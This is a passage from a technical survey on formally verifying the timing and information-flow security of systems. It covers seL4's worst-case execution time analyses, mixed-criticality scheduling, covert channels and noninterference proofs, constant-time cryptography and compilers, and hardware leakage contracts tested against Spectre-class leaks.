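| Page fault | 175.5 | 18.9 |
| Interrupt | 104.7 | 13.1 |

An interrupt can arrive just as the longest system call begins, so the response time is at most the time to complete that call plus the time to handle the interrupt. This bound is 492.1 microseconds if the designer restricts programs mainly to messaging, and 1.74 milliseconds if programs can make any call.

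The computed bounds are about five to ten times the measured times. The true worst case lies between the two, and nobody could produce it deliberately because the caches chose at random which data to replace. Because of this randomness, only the most recently used data could be assumed to still be in the cache, so the analysis treated each 32-kibibyte cache as a simpler 8-kibibyte one. In a separate comparison, the researchers restricted the analysis to the exact instructions that had run on the board. The estimates were still about six times the measured times on average, so much of the gap came from the hardware model.

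Impossible paths also raised the computed bounds considerably. The researchers reduced the bound for unrestricted calls from over 20 milliseconds to 1.6 by excluding such paths by hand. In the restricted system, one impossible path began when a program replied to a message. The kernel then deletes the single-use token that permitted the reply, using general deletion code that contains a slow route for other kinds of object. A reply token can never take that route, but the binary alone does not show this.

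The analysis also led the team to change the kernel. The scheduler had been leaving blocked threads in its queue, which saved time in the common case but meant that in the worst case it had to remove a great many at once. The team dropped this optimisation and added preemption points to the code that creates and deletes objects. Nobody had finished verifying these changes, so the time bounds applied to a slightly different kernel from the one that had been proved correct.

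### Which parts were proved?

Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, analysed the verified kernel instead and replaced most of the manual work with proofs. The existing check that seL4's binary matches its C code had already related the two programs step by step, so the researchers could prove a fact about the C code, where the meaning of the data is clearer, and use it to analyse the binary.

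| Step | 2011 analysis | 2017 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Tool without a proof | Proved, except for a final conversion |
| Loop bounds | 56, set by hand | All 69 proved |
| Impossible paths | Excluded by hand | Refuted automatically by a solver |
| Pipeline and caches | Trusted model | Trusted model |
| Longest path | Trusted solver | Trusted solver |

One of their examples is a loop that adds 4 to a register r in each round and stops when r equals 256. If r starts at zero, the tool proves by induction that r − 4n stays constant, where n is the number of rounds, and that r never skips past 256. The loop therefore runs at most 64 times. Where the tool's own analysis was not enough, the researchers added statements to the C code and proved them in Isabelle. They needed 23 for the whole kernel, including seven to show that deleting a reply token never takes the slow route.

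The processor was older, an ARM1136 at 532 MHz, again with the second-level cache off. In a fixed configuration, where programs can't create or delete objects after start-up, excluding impossible paths cut the bound from 1,193,000 cycles to 532,000, or one millisecond. With general use of the kernel, the bound fell only from 6,894,000 cycles to 6,349,000, or about 12 milliseconds, because a single loop over a large object took most of the time.

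The general figure is not a bound on the kernel as it stood, because Sewell and colleagues treated three operations for cancelling messages as if they already had preemption points, which the verified kernel lacked. They also assumed that no object was larger than 64 kibibytes. They proved that once this limit holds, it continues to hold, but the first user program has to establish it.

Shortening a verified kernel's response time can require changing far more proof than code. The researchers made object creation interruptible by adding 62 lines of C and removing 56. An experienced verification engineer then spent nine weeks repairing the proofs and changed roughly 20,000 lines. Programs could now create objects of any size while the bound on response time stayed at about one millisecond, provided they did not delete any objects.

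### Which processors can still be analysed?

These bounds no longer apply to the current kernel. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, write that seL4 has "lost any hard real-time guarantees". According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper*, all kernel operations have a known time bound, but this claim relies on the 2011 and 2017 analyses. The kernel has since become more complex and moved to 64-bit processors, and the old analysis tool is no longer maintained.

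The harder problem was that Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction can take when it introduced processors that execute instructions out of order. It stopped even for its simpler in-order designs. Without those figures, an analyst has no safe upper limit on instruction times to put into the model. Blackham and colleagues had already met a milder form of this problem with the Cortex-A8, whose official documents were incomplete and in places inaccurate.

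Arm has since resumed publication for its in-order processors, and Sillitoe and colleagues expect to analyse seL4 on one of them. Their main target is CVA6, a 64-bit RISC-V processor with an open design. They simulate each of its execution units with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker to try to prove that the unit never takes longer. If the proof fails, they raise the limit or correct their assumptions about the inputs. They expect to finish this work in early 2027.

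Their new analysis tool can already process the whole kernel in about three hours. It gives a bound of 21 million cycles, but the calculation uses invented instruction times and assumes that no loop runs more than 10 iterations, so the researchers call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. A few loops have no fixed limit because they traverse queues whose length depends on how the designer configures the system. For these, the bound will have to be a formula, or the kernel will need more preemption points.

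The method therefore remains practical for fairly simple processors with published timings or an open design. Applying it to a fast processor whose maker keeps the details secret would mean guessing the numbers that the bound depends on.

### Carrying costs back to the source

A bound on a binary does not help a programmer who wants to reason about the source code. The CerCo project (short for Certified Complexity) set out to build a verified C compiler that reports the cost of the machine code as annotations in the source. Amadio, Ayache and colleagues (2018), in *Certifying cost annotations in compilers*, describe how it works:

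1. The compiler puts labels at important points in the source, such as the start of a loop body.
2. Each stage of compilation preserves the labels and their order.
3. The compiler adds up the cycles of the machine instructions between one label and the next.
4. It replaces each label in the source with an instruction that adds this number to a variable called `cost`.

If the code before a loop takes 20 cycles and each iteration takes 12, a programmer can prove from the annotated source that the code and n iterations together take 20 + 12n cycles. The result is a safe upper bound if every loop in the machine code passes through a label. It is also precise if all paths from one label to the next take the same number of cycles.

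The method resembles the proofs of stack bounds, but it counts cycles instead of bytes. Unlike the size of a stack frame, which is fixed at compile time, the duration of an instruction can depend on what ran before it. Suppose a round takes 12 cycles when its data are in the cache and 112 when they are not. If each label is annotated with a single cycle count, that count must be 112 to be safe, and the bound for 100 rounds rises from 1,220 cycles to 11,220.

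Amadio and colleagues assume they have a good estimate of how many cycles each instruction takes. They formalised the method for a toy compiler and tested it on an unverified compiler for a large part of C. Sewell and colleagues note that CerCo mostly targeted simple processors with predictable timing, where its results can be extremely precise, and that its design makes it hard to add compiler optimisations.

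### Getting a turn on the processor

Even if every kernel call is short, a program may never run because others keep using the processor. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, give the example of a drone whose flight control might run ten times a second, while its network driver must respond much more often or lose data. The driver therefore needs the higher priority, even though losing some data is harmless and missing a flight-control deadline may be harmful. If priority alone decides what runs, a driver stuck in a loop can keep flight control from ever running.

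In a *mixed-criticality system*, programs whose failures differ in severity share a processor. seL4's version for such systems, MCS, adds an object called a *scheduling context*, which contains a *budget* C and a *period* T. A thread can run only if it has a scheduling context, and it can use at most C units of time in each period of T. When the thread uses up its budget, the kernel stops treating it as runnable, whatever its priority. As with memory, programs need a capability to use a scheduling context.

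Heiser (2026), in *MCS Safety*, shows one context with a budget of 2 and a period of 3, and another with a budget of 250 and a period of 1,000. Suppose the driver has the first and flight control the second. In any stretch of R units, the driver can start at most ⌈R/3⌉ periods (R/3 rounded up) and use 2 units in each. The longest time flight control can take to finish is therefore the smallest R for which

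R = 250 + 2⌈R/3⌉.

The answer is 750, well before the end of its period. This holds even if the driver is malicious, because the kernel enforces the budget.

The calculation leaves out the kernel's own running time. If the kernel takes 0.2 units each time the driver runs, the 2 in the formula becomes 2.2 and flight control takes up to about 939 units. At 0.3 units, flight control can miss its deadline of 1,000. Guaranteeing deadlines therefore requires both a scheduling calculation and a bound on the kernel's execution time.

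A budget caps the processor time a program can use but doesn't guarantee that the program will get that much. Designers can give out more time in total than the processor has, which makes sense when critical programs rarely need their full budgets. They must then set priorities and budgets so that the critical programs still finish on time when all the programs are busy.

Shared services add another difficulty. If flight control and the driver both use a server that stores the drone's route, the server can run on the budget of whichever program called it. That budget may run out while the server is halfway through an update. The kernel then raises a timeout exception, and the system's designer has to decide how to handle it, for instance by lending the server emergency time or undoing the update. Heiser would prefer to prevent such timeouts altogether, and a proposal for budget thresholds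 is under discussion.

MCS was hard to verify. According to slides from the seL4 Foundation, it added about 15% more code and new kinds of kernel object. In May 2026 Heiser expected the functional correctness proof to take until mid-2027, but the company Proofcraft finished it for 64-bit RISC-V in June 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress in July, and that work on the two proofs had uncovered several of the faults fixed in that release.

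The finished proof does not show that a particular thread meets its deadline. That also depends on the budgets the designer chose and on the missing execution-time bounds. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* sets out a plan to combine the proof, budgets and bounds in a single framework, which Heiser expects in September 2027.

### Joining scheduling theory to code

The calculation for flight control is a simple *response-time analysis*, which uses the rate at which jobs arrive and the longest time each can run to bound how long any job takes to finish. Researchers have published many such analyses for more complicated schedulers, but some of their pen-and-paper proofs were wrong. *CertiCAN*, a paper on checking the timing of the CAN networks used in vehicles, cites a flaw in the original analysis of CAN messages and a more recent series of mistakes in analyses of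 tasks that suspend themselves.

Prosa is a library of response-time analyses with proofs checked in Rocq (formerly Coq). This removes errors from the mathematics, but the analysis may still describe a different scheduler from the one that runs. *RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2025) mentions two published analyses of a scheduler in ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots. Both gave a bound for a case where a task could wait forever. The analyses were correct for their models, but the models misrepresented how the software collected the tasks waiting to run.

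ProKOS was an early attempt to close this gap. It connected Prosa to RT-CertiKOS, a real-time version of CertiKOS. A timer interrupts this kernel at regular intervals, and the scheduler then decides which job gets the next interval, or *quantum*. The theorem bounds response times in quanta. It assumes that the scheduler's work fits into a fraction of each quantum, and does not calculate how long the C code takes. If the processor runs that code too slowly, a job gets less of each quantum than the theorem assumes.

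Bedarkar and colleagues included the scheduler's own time. Their system, RefinedProsa, covers schedulers that don't use interrupts, which are common in very small devices. They wrote an example in C called Rössl, which repeatedly checks for new jobs, picks the one with the highest priority and runs it to the end. The proof has three stages:

1. They divide the code into short actions, such as reading a message or choosing a job, and prove that these always occur in a permitted order.
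2. They assume a maximum duration for each action, and a record of when each one happened that is consistent with those maximums.
3. They use Prosa to bound every job's response time, counting the scheduler's work as time when the processor is unavailable to jobs.

The first stage is a functional proof about the C code. Only the second uses information about the hardware, in the form of assumed durations, which engineers can obtain by worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis or, less safely, by measurement. The jobs must also stay within their own time limits, because a scheduler without interrupts cannot stop one that runs too long.

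## Why can a correct system still leak information?

A program can return every result correctly and on time and still leak data that its user wanted to keep private. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data. An operating system can stop the service from reading or changing the customer's other data, but the service has to read the data it works on, and it may send that data to the service's owner.

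Suppose the service calculates income tax. It could calculate the tax correctly and still reveal the customer's income to the service's owner. The customer usually wouldn't notice this leak, whereas a wrong answer would be evidence of an error. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

A method for preventing leaks has to work for any program, including one written to leak. Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because even input, output and taking turns on the processor involve the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed that the customer should determine everything the service's owner could observe. This includes the bill, which can reveal something about the customer's data if it depends on how much work the service did. The operating system would have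 to enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the service down. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but might be inefficient, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Kinds of channel

A *covert channel* is a flow of information through a mechanism not meant for communication. It is also called a *side channel* if a program leaks a secret through it accidentally, as when an encryption program's running time depends on the key. Other covert channels require a program that has the secret and leaks it deliberately. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) treat deliberate leaking as the worst case and try to prevent it, because an attacker may be able to exploit bugs in any complex unverified program to make it leak secrets.

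A covert channel is a *storage channel* if the receiver reads some changed state and needs no clock, for example by getting an error that the disk is full. It is a *timing channel* if the receiver learns from when events happen, for example by noticing a delay caused by another program's use of a cache.

Wray's *An analysis of covert timing channels* (1991) questioned the division between storage and timing channels because some channels have features of both. In the best-known example, one program's request leaves a disk's arm in a position that can affect the order in which the disk completes another program's requests. Lecture slides from UC Davis point out that this looks like a storage channel because it uses the order of events and no clock. It also looks like a timing channel, because the order depends on when each request finishes. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and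 Analysis*, jokes that it is either "a timing channel with a storage exploitation" or the reverse.

The terms "storage channel" and "timing channel" describe how a receiver uses a channel more than how the channel works. The contents of a cache are also stored state, and a program needs a clock to learn about them only because it can't read them directly. For someone writing a proof, whether the model includes that state matters more than which term applies.

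### What a full disk reveals

Virgil Gligor wrote most of *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), which the US National Computer Security Center published for developers and evaluators of secure systems. He agrees that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and keeps the two terms only for consistency with the official evaluation criteria. A shared limit on a resource can also act as a covert channel, because it is state that one program can change and another can notice. If users with different clearances share a disk, a pool of memory or a fixed-size table, whether one user's request succeeds depends on how much the others have taken. Gligor calls this a *resource-exhaustion channel*.

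Strengthening a file system's specification can make a covert channel unavoidable. If the specification allows `ENOSPC` at any time, the error may or may not reveal anything about other programs. If it allows the error only when the disk is really full, every correct implementation reveals through its errors that other programs have used up the space.

Another of Gligor's examples is directory deletion. Unix returns an error when a user tries to remove a directory that still contains something, so a user who is not allowed to see inside a directory can learn from the error that it is not empty. Multics, an older operating system, could remove a directory together with its contents, so it did not have this channel. Changing Unix to match would remove the leak but break programs that rely on the current behavior.

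While working on an experimental secure kernel at MITRE, an American research organisation, Millen proved that it satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules about which programs may read and write which data. The kernel's designer then explained that a program with access to secret data could still signal to one without it by using up the disk quota. The proof was still valid because rules of this kind govern objects, such as files, and as Gligor explains, covert channels use variables that people do not normally think of as objects. For years nobody would say publicly whether attackers had used covert channels, until, Millen reports, Bob Morris confirmed at a workshop that they had.

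Gligor's main remedy is to give each security level a fixed part of the resource instead of sharing it. However, a level that runs out then can't use space another level has left unused.

### Comparing two runs

*Noninterference* is the property that nothing one domain does changes what another domain, not allowed to learn from it, can observe. Here a *security domain* is a group of programs that share permissions. Suppose a domain called High holds a secret that a domain called Low must not learn. Write s ~ t if everything Low can observe is the same in states s and t, and let sₙ be the state that the system reaches from s after n steps. If the system is deterministic, noninterference requires that for all reachable states s and t, and every n,

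if s ~ t, then sₙ ~ tₙ.

The states s and t may differ in High's secret, but if the two runs look the same to Low at every step, Low can't learn anything about the secret.

Suppose a disk has 10 free blocks. High stores a document whose secret length is either 3 or 8 blocks. Low then tries to write 4 blocks.

| | High's document needs 3 blocks | High's document needs 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disk, 10 blocks free | High succeeds, Low succeeds | High succeeds, Low gets `ENOSPC` |
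| Separate halves, 5 blocks each | High succeeds, Low succeeds | High gets `ENOSPC`, Low succeeds |

All four runs are functionally correct, because each program gets an error only when the space available to it is too small. But on the shared disk, Low's result depends on the length of High's document. Giving each program its own half of the disk removes the leak, but High can no longer store the long document.

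The table also shows why functional correctness does not imply noninterference. A verifier checks correctness by comparing each run with the specification, and both runs on the shared disk pass. The leak appears only when the verifier compares the two runs with each other.

Goguen and Meseguer gave the first general definition of noninterference in 1982, in a slightly different form. As Gligor explains it, one takes a sequence w of inputs that ends with an input from Low, and writes w/High for the same sequence without any of High's inputs. High does not interfere with Low if, for every such w,

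Low(w) = Low(w/High),

where Low(w) is the output that Low gets from its last input. This definition compares what happened with what would have happened if High had done nothing. Checking every possible history would be hopeless for a real system, but Goguen and Meseguer later proved that it is enough to check single steps. A verifier has to show that no input from High takes the system to a state that Low could ever distinguish from the one before.

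### How refinement can give away a secret

Even if a specification seems to keep a secret, a program that refines it may not. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a specification for a random-number function that anyone can call. It requires only that the function return an integer. A programmer can satisfy it by returning the value of a secret variable:

| Secret | Results the specification allows | Result of the implementation |
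|---|---|---|
| 17 | Any integer | 17 |
| 42 | Any integer | 42 |

A system can leak a secret even when it provably refines a specification that allows the same results whatever the secret is. The refinement proof shows only that the implementation's behaviour is always among those the specification allows. When the specification allows several results, the implementation can use the secret to choose among them, so the result it produces can reveal information about the secret.

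One remedy is to require that any two runs of the specification that begin the same for Low stay the same for Low, whichever permitted choices the system makes in each. The random-number specification fails this test because two runs from the same state can return 17 and 42. Every run of an implementation is also a run of the specification, so if the specification passes, the implementation does too, and refinement preserves secrecy. But the specification then can't contain any free choice whose outcome Low can see.

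### The proof for seL4

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The researchers assumed that once the system had started, all programs outside the kernel were malicious and worked together. These programs may know all the code and the whole configuration, and may make any system call, but they do not know the private contents of other domains.

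A policy determines which domains may send information to which others. It may let a network domain send to a mail filter, and the filter send to an office domain, without letting the network send to the office directly. For a domain p and a number of steps n, the *sources* of p are the domains that may send it information during those steps, directly or through others. The property that Murray and colleagues proved is a form of noninterference called *nonleakage*:

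if states s and t agree on the scheduler's state and on the contents of all the sources of p, then p's contents agree in every pair of states that the system can reach from s and t in n steps.

Changing a secret in any other domain therefore makes no difference to p. A domain's "contents" include anything the kernel might reveal to it in the result of a system call. Under nonleakage, p can still learn that another domain has run. Goguen and Meseguer's definition would forbid this, but that definition would make little sense for seL4, whose domains run on a schedule that everyone may know.

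seL4's original scheduler did not isolate domains from one another, so the team added one that does, using a fixed schedule. For example, the new scheduler might run domain 1 for two timer ticks, domain 2 for ten and domain 1 for another five, then repeat. Within a domain, it runs the ready thread with the highest priority. If no thread is ready, the processor idles until the domain's time is up. Nothing a domain does can change which domain the scheduler chooses next. The drawback, as with the divided disk, is that one domain can't use time that another leaves unused.

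Nonleakage refers to every pair of states the system can reach, so it fails if the specification contains a choice that a program can see. seL4's abstract specification contained several. In some places the C code consulted data that the specification left out, so the specification treated the outcome as a free choice even though user programs could see it. The attempted proof exposed these choices as possible leaks. The team added the missing detail to the specification, then had to re-prove functional correctness and integrity (that programs change only what they have authority to change). The team also had to remove the specification's freedom to run any thread, or none. Some choices remain, such as how the kernel assigns certain internal identifiers to address spaces, but the team proved that programs never see them.

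Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage by checking one step at a time. If the running domain has no permission to affect p, the earlier integrity theorem shows that p does not change. Most of the work concerned the scheduler and domains that may communicate. For example, when the kernel switches domains, it reuses a page of memory that every thread can read, so they had to prove that nothing from the previous domain remained there. When one domain sends a notification to another, the kernel has to read the receiver's state to deliver it, so they proved that the effects the sender can see do not depend on that state.

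The theorem applies only to systems that the designer has set up with certain restrictions:

- Devices can't write directly to memory.
- The only interrupt is the timer's, because the kernel does not isolate one domain's interrupts from another's. Device drivers must keep checking their devices instead.
- Domains can't destroy the communication channels between them. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so the effect of deleting a capability could reveal whether another domain still held one. The designer prevents this by keeping a spare copy of each capability that crosses between domains, in a place no program can reach.
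- One-way communication between domains has to use notifications or shared memory. In seL4's ordinary message passing, the sender waits for the receiver, so information also flows back to the sender.

The problem with deleting objects surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Still, the researchers found no leak that required repairs to existing C code. Apart from adding the new scheduler, they made only one small code change, to simplify the proof. Most of the kernel's services remain available inside each domain, which can contain a modified Linux system with its applications.

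The work took about 51 person-months, of which 26 went to the security proofs, 2 to the new scheduler and 23 to making the specification more deterministic so that it was ready for refinement. Even so, the team estimated that working on the abstract specification again saved far more effort than it required.

### A different approach in CertiKOS

Costanzo, Shao and Gu (2016) use a different method for a version of the CertiKOS kernel in *End-to-end Verification of Information-flow Security for C and Assembly Programs*. They define an *observation function*, which gives the part of a state that a particular observer can see. Two states are indistinguishable to that observer if the function gives the same result for both. The function can differ between levels of description. At the top level it might give the output a program has produced, and at the bottom level the contents of its registers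 and memory.

Costanzo and colleagues then connect the levels with a stronger kind of refinement proof, which guarantees that states an observer can't distinguish at one level remain indistinguishable at the next. An ordinary refinement proof doesn't guarantee this, as the random-number function shows. Murray and colleagues instead changed the specification so that ordinary refinement would preserve secrecy.

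The CertiKOS proof also covers more of the code. Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler worked correctly and that about 450 lines of assembly code matched their specification. Costanzo and colleagues verified both the C and the assembly code, and their theorem extends to a model of x86 assembly based on CompCert's. But models of this kind describe registers and memory and leave out caches and the time an instruction takes, so the CertiKOS proof does not rule out timing channels either.

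### Channels outside the model

Murray and colleagues explicitly exclude timing channels. Their model includes time only as a series of timer ticks, which every domain may observe, and treats everything a domain does between two ticks as one step. On a real machine, the kernel runs with interrupts off, so a system call that begins just before a tick can delay the switch to the next domain. The length of the delay depends on what the previous domain was doing. The researchers knew of this channel, and of others through shared caches and devices, and left designers to deal with them separately.

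They say that the theorem has meaning only at the level of the abstract specification, although it is true of the C code. What it covers depends on where the information is and on whether the kernel uses it:

| Where one domain might leave a trace | Does the proof rule out the leak? |
|---|---|
| Registers, memory and other state in the specification | Yes |
| Kernel data missing from the specification, which affect what programs see | Yes, because they would appear as a visible free choice |
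| A hardware register missing from the model, which the kernel never reads | No |
| The contents of a cache, which affect only speed | No |

Murray and colleagues illustrate the third case by imagining the kernel adapted to a new processor, which has extra registers that user programs can read. The engineers forget to make the kernel clear these registers when it switches domains, so one domain could read what another left there. The proof might still succeed, because neither the specification nor the kernel's code refers to those registers. The fault violates the assumption that the hardware matches its model. Because this channel needs no clock, it is a storage channel, so even the claim that seL4 has no storage channels depends on how complete the model is.

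The theorem may not rule out a leak through the cache, even when every instruction returns the result the model predicts. Suppose two runs have the same register and memory contents when Low starts, but High has pushed Low's data out of the cache only in the first. Low's next read returns the same value in both runs but takes longer in the first. The model has no cache, so it represents both situations as the same state, and the condition for noninterference holds. To distinguish them, the model would have to describe the cache, but Buckley and colleagues point out that the published description of a processor deliberately omits such details.

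## Can processor behaviour below the instruction set be specified?

A processor's manual describes its *instruction set*: the registers and memory that programs can use, and how each instruction changes them. Arm publishes this description as a formal model that a computer can read, while Intel and AMD use prose and pseudocode. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines a simple processor as implementing its instruction set correctly if it passes through the same states of registers and memory as a machine that executes one instruction at a time. The manufacturer can choose how the processor gets from one state to the next.

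Manufacturers use this freedom mostly to gain speed. A *cache* stores recently used data so that reading it again takes a few clock cycles instead of hundreds. A *branch predictor* predicts which path a program will take at its next branch, and in *speculative execution* the processor executes instructions on that path before the prediction has been checked. Power management raises and lowers the clock frequency. None of these techniques changes the results that the manual specifies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automated hardware testing, therefore treats the resulting leaks as legitimate design choices that become vulnerabilities once somebody exploits them.

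### What Spectre and Meltdown undid

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack on processors that execute instructions before confirming that they should run. If the instructions should not have run, the processor restores its registers and memory but doesn't fully restore its caches. Data that those instructions handled can therefore affect how long later instructions take.

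Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading the list there. A verifier can prove from the rules of the programming language, or from the instruction set, that the program never reads past the end. The theorem is true, because no completed instruction does so. But a processor that predicts the outcome of the check may briefly read past the end, and the data it reads can leave a trace in the cache. As Reineke points out, data may leak even if the program's results do not logically depend on it.

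Many arguments for secrecy had this form. Web browsers, for instance, rely on checks of this kind to confine code from untrusted sites. Meltdown similarly weakened the hardware barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel. The same problem affects newer designs such as CHERI, an instruction set that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer. CHERI blocks forbidden reads in completed instructions, but speculative execution can bypass its checks unless the chip's designers prevent it.

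Researchers have kept the instruction set as their model of the processor and added a record of what each instruction may reveal. Modelling caches and predictors directly is impractical because manufacturers keep the designs of commercial chips secret, and a complete model would be out of date when the next chip appeared.

### A comparison function, written two ways

Cryptographers had been using such a record for years before 2018. A program's *leakage trace* lists the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. Often it also includes the operands of instructions whose duration varies, such as division on many chips. A program is *constant-time* if, whatever its secrets are,

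equal public inputs ⇒ equal leakage traces.

The constant-time property is a form of noninterference in which the observer sees the trace. The name is slightly misleading, because a constant-time program may take longer on a longer message, provided the length is public.

Suppose a function compares a public guess of three digits with a secret code. One version compares the digits in order and stops at the first difference. The other starts with d = 0 and, for every position i, sets

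d := d OR (guess[i] XOR code[i]).

XOR gives zero only when two numbers are equal, and OR keeps every 1 bit that has appeared so far, so d ends at zero only if all three digits match. For the guess 7, 2, 5, the two versions leave these traces:

| Secret code | Version that stops early | Version that always finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 9 | Read 0, equal; read 1, equal; read 2, different | Read 0; read 1; read 2 (d = 12) |
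| 4, 2, 5 | Read 0, different | Read 0; read 1; read 2 (d = 3) |

Both versions correctly report a mismatch for both codes, but the first version's traces depend on the code, so its running time can reveal how many leading digits are right. The second version's traces are the same for both codes, including the loop's own branches. The value of d depends on the code, but the program never uses it as an address or to choose a path during the loop.

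Tools can check automatically that a program is constant-time. CT-Verif joins two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and uses a solver to prove that their traces stay equal. The cryptographic library HACL* has a proof that its source code is constant-time, while BoringSSL and BearSSL follow the same rules without a formal proof.

### Compilers that undo the work

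The two versions return the same results, so an ordinary compiler may replace the second with something like the first. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often compilers do this to real cryptography. They compiled eight widely used libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM, and obtained 6,608 binaries. In 44,604 experiments, they then ran each cryptographic function with different secret keys and compared the branches and memory addresses.

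Schneider and colleagues reported secret-dependent operations to the developers of five of the eight libraries, including HACL*. Some of the problems were already in the source, but compilers had introduced many of the others by replacing an arithmetic pattern with a branch or a table lookup. The most common architectures, 64-bit x86 and Arm, were less affected. The researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit each case, and some may be harmless.

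One way to stop a compiler from introducing timing leaks is to prove that it preserves the constant-time property. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) requires that for every program there be a function γ such that, if the source always produces the trace k, the compiled code always produces γ(k). The compiler may add, remove or reorder memory accesses, but γ may depend only on the program, so compilation cannot add secrets to the trace.

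Jasmin, a language for writing cryptography, has a compiler of this kind. According to *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025), it performs few optimisations and gives the programmer much control. *SNIP* (2024) reports that researchers first proved that the compiler preserves noninterference on a machine without speculation, and that others later extended such proofs to speculation. Spilling variables to memory can introduce speculative leaks, but Jasmin's compiler never does this by itself, because programmers must decide which variables go in registers and which on the stack. However, programmers have to learn a special language, and Schneider and colleagues note that few projects use compilers of this sort.

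### A contract with the hardware

A constant-time proof protects a secret only if the hardware reveals nothing beyond the leakage trace. This assumption was mostly unwritten before 2018, when Spectre showed that modern processors violate it. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a statement about hardware, which can be tested or proved.

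Let C(p, s) be the trace that a *leakage contract* assigns to program p when it starts in state s. Let H(p, s) be everything an observer of the hardware can see during the same run, such as the contents of the caches. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all starting states s and t,

if C(p, s) = C(p, t), then H(p, s) = H(p, t).

Two runs that look alike under the contract also look alike to the observer, provided they start with the same microarchitectural state, meaning the same contents of caches, predictors and similar parts.

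Reineke illustrates the definition with a chip that takes 32 cycles to execute a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Three contracts for it could be:

- **Expose the number being divided.** The chip violates this contract. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 give the same contract trace, but one takes a single cycle and the other takes 32.
- **Expose the divisor.** The chip satisfies this one, but programmers may then not divide by a secret that is either 7 or 8, although both take 32 cycles.
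- **Expose only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.** The chip satisfies this contract too, and it exposes exactly what the chip leaks.

A contract is *sound* for a chip if it includes every leak, and *precise* if it includes little else. A contract that exposed every operand would be sound for this chip, but any program that computed with a secret would count as leaking it.

Programmers can now prove their part without knowing how the cache works, and chip designers can prove theirs without knowing which programs will run. If a programmer proves that equal public inputs give equal contract traces, and a designer proves that equal contract traces give equal observations, then equal public inputs give equal observations. Time protection in seL4 depends on a different hardware guarantee, that the kernel can clear or divide the state that programs share.

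Guarnieri and colleagues built four basic contracts by varying what a contract exposes and whether it includes the paths a processor takes by mistake. They proved which of the four hold for a simple model of an out-of-order processor, which starts an instruction as soon as its data are ready.

| Exposed | On the correct path only | On mispredicted paths too |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses | Holds for simple in-order processors, but not for modern out-of-order ones | Holds for the out-of-order model |
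| Loaded values as well | Holds with several proposed defences against Spectre | Gives no secrecy for anything a program loads |

The defences in the table, such as delaying a read until the processor has confirmed the path, help a browser that confines untrusted code. With them, the browser needs only ordinary bounds checks, because data that the processor reads only on a wrongly predicted path stays secret. The defences are less helpful for cryptography, because the program has to load the secret. Even with them, constant-time code still needs extra checks or instructions that block speculation.

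### Testing chips whose design is secret

Outsiders cannot prove that a commercial chip satisfies a contract, but they can test it for violations. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that runs random programs on a real processor. For each program, the tool finds pairs of inputs with the same contract trace, then checks whether their hardware traces, which record their effects on the cache, differ. It doesn't need to predict what the cache will contain, because it compares contract traces only with each other and hardware traces only with each other.

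The researchers tested two Intel processors, a Skylake and a Coffee Lake, for up to 24 hours per experiment. Against a contract that allowed no speculative leaks, Revizor took about five minutes on average to find a leak of the original Spectre type and 73 minutes for another type. It also found new variants, in which the duration of a division affected the cache. On the Coffee Lake chip, Revizor showed that a speculative write can alter the cache, contrary to what some proposed defences against Spectre had assumed.

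Several experiments found no violation, including one with only arithmetic instructions. Oleksenko and colleagues stress that such a result doesn't prove there are no leaks. Revizor tested only a small fraction of the possible programs and monitored only one cache.

That version of Revizor tested programs in isolation. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* to test the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs. In 88 machine-days on three Intel and three AMD processors, the extended tool found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. One leak exposed one virtual machine's cached data to another, and a second exposed values the kernel had recently stored. AMD issued fixes for what it called transient scheduler attacks. *SKYFALL*, a page by the researchers who found a later attack, describes how gaps in these fixes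 helped them recover data from virtual machines that AMD's hardware is supposed to protect even from the computer's operator.

Other disclosures in 2026 affected every major processor family:

- In August, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that commercial out-of-order RISC-V designs from SiFive and T-Head were vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre. Existing software defences for other processors do not transfer directly to RISC-V.
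- The same month, Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reported that two MIT researchers had got past Spectre defences from both Intel and AMD.
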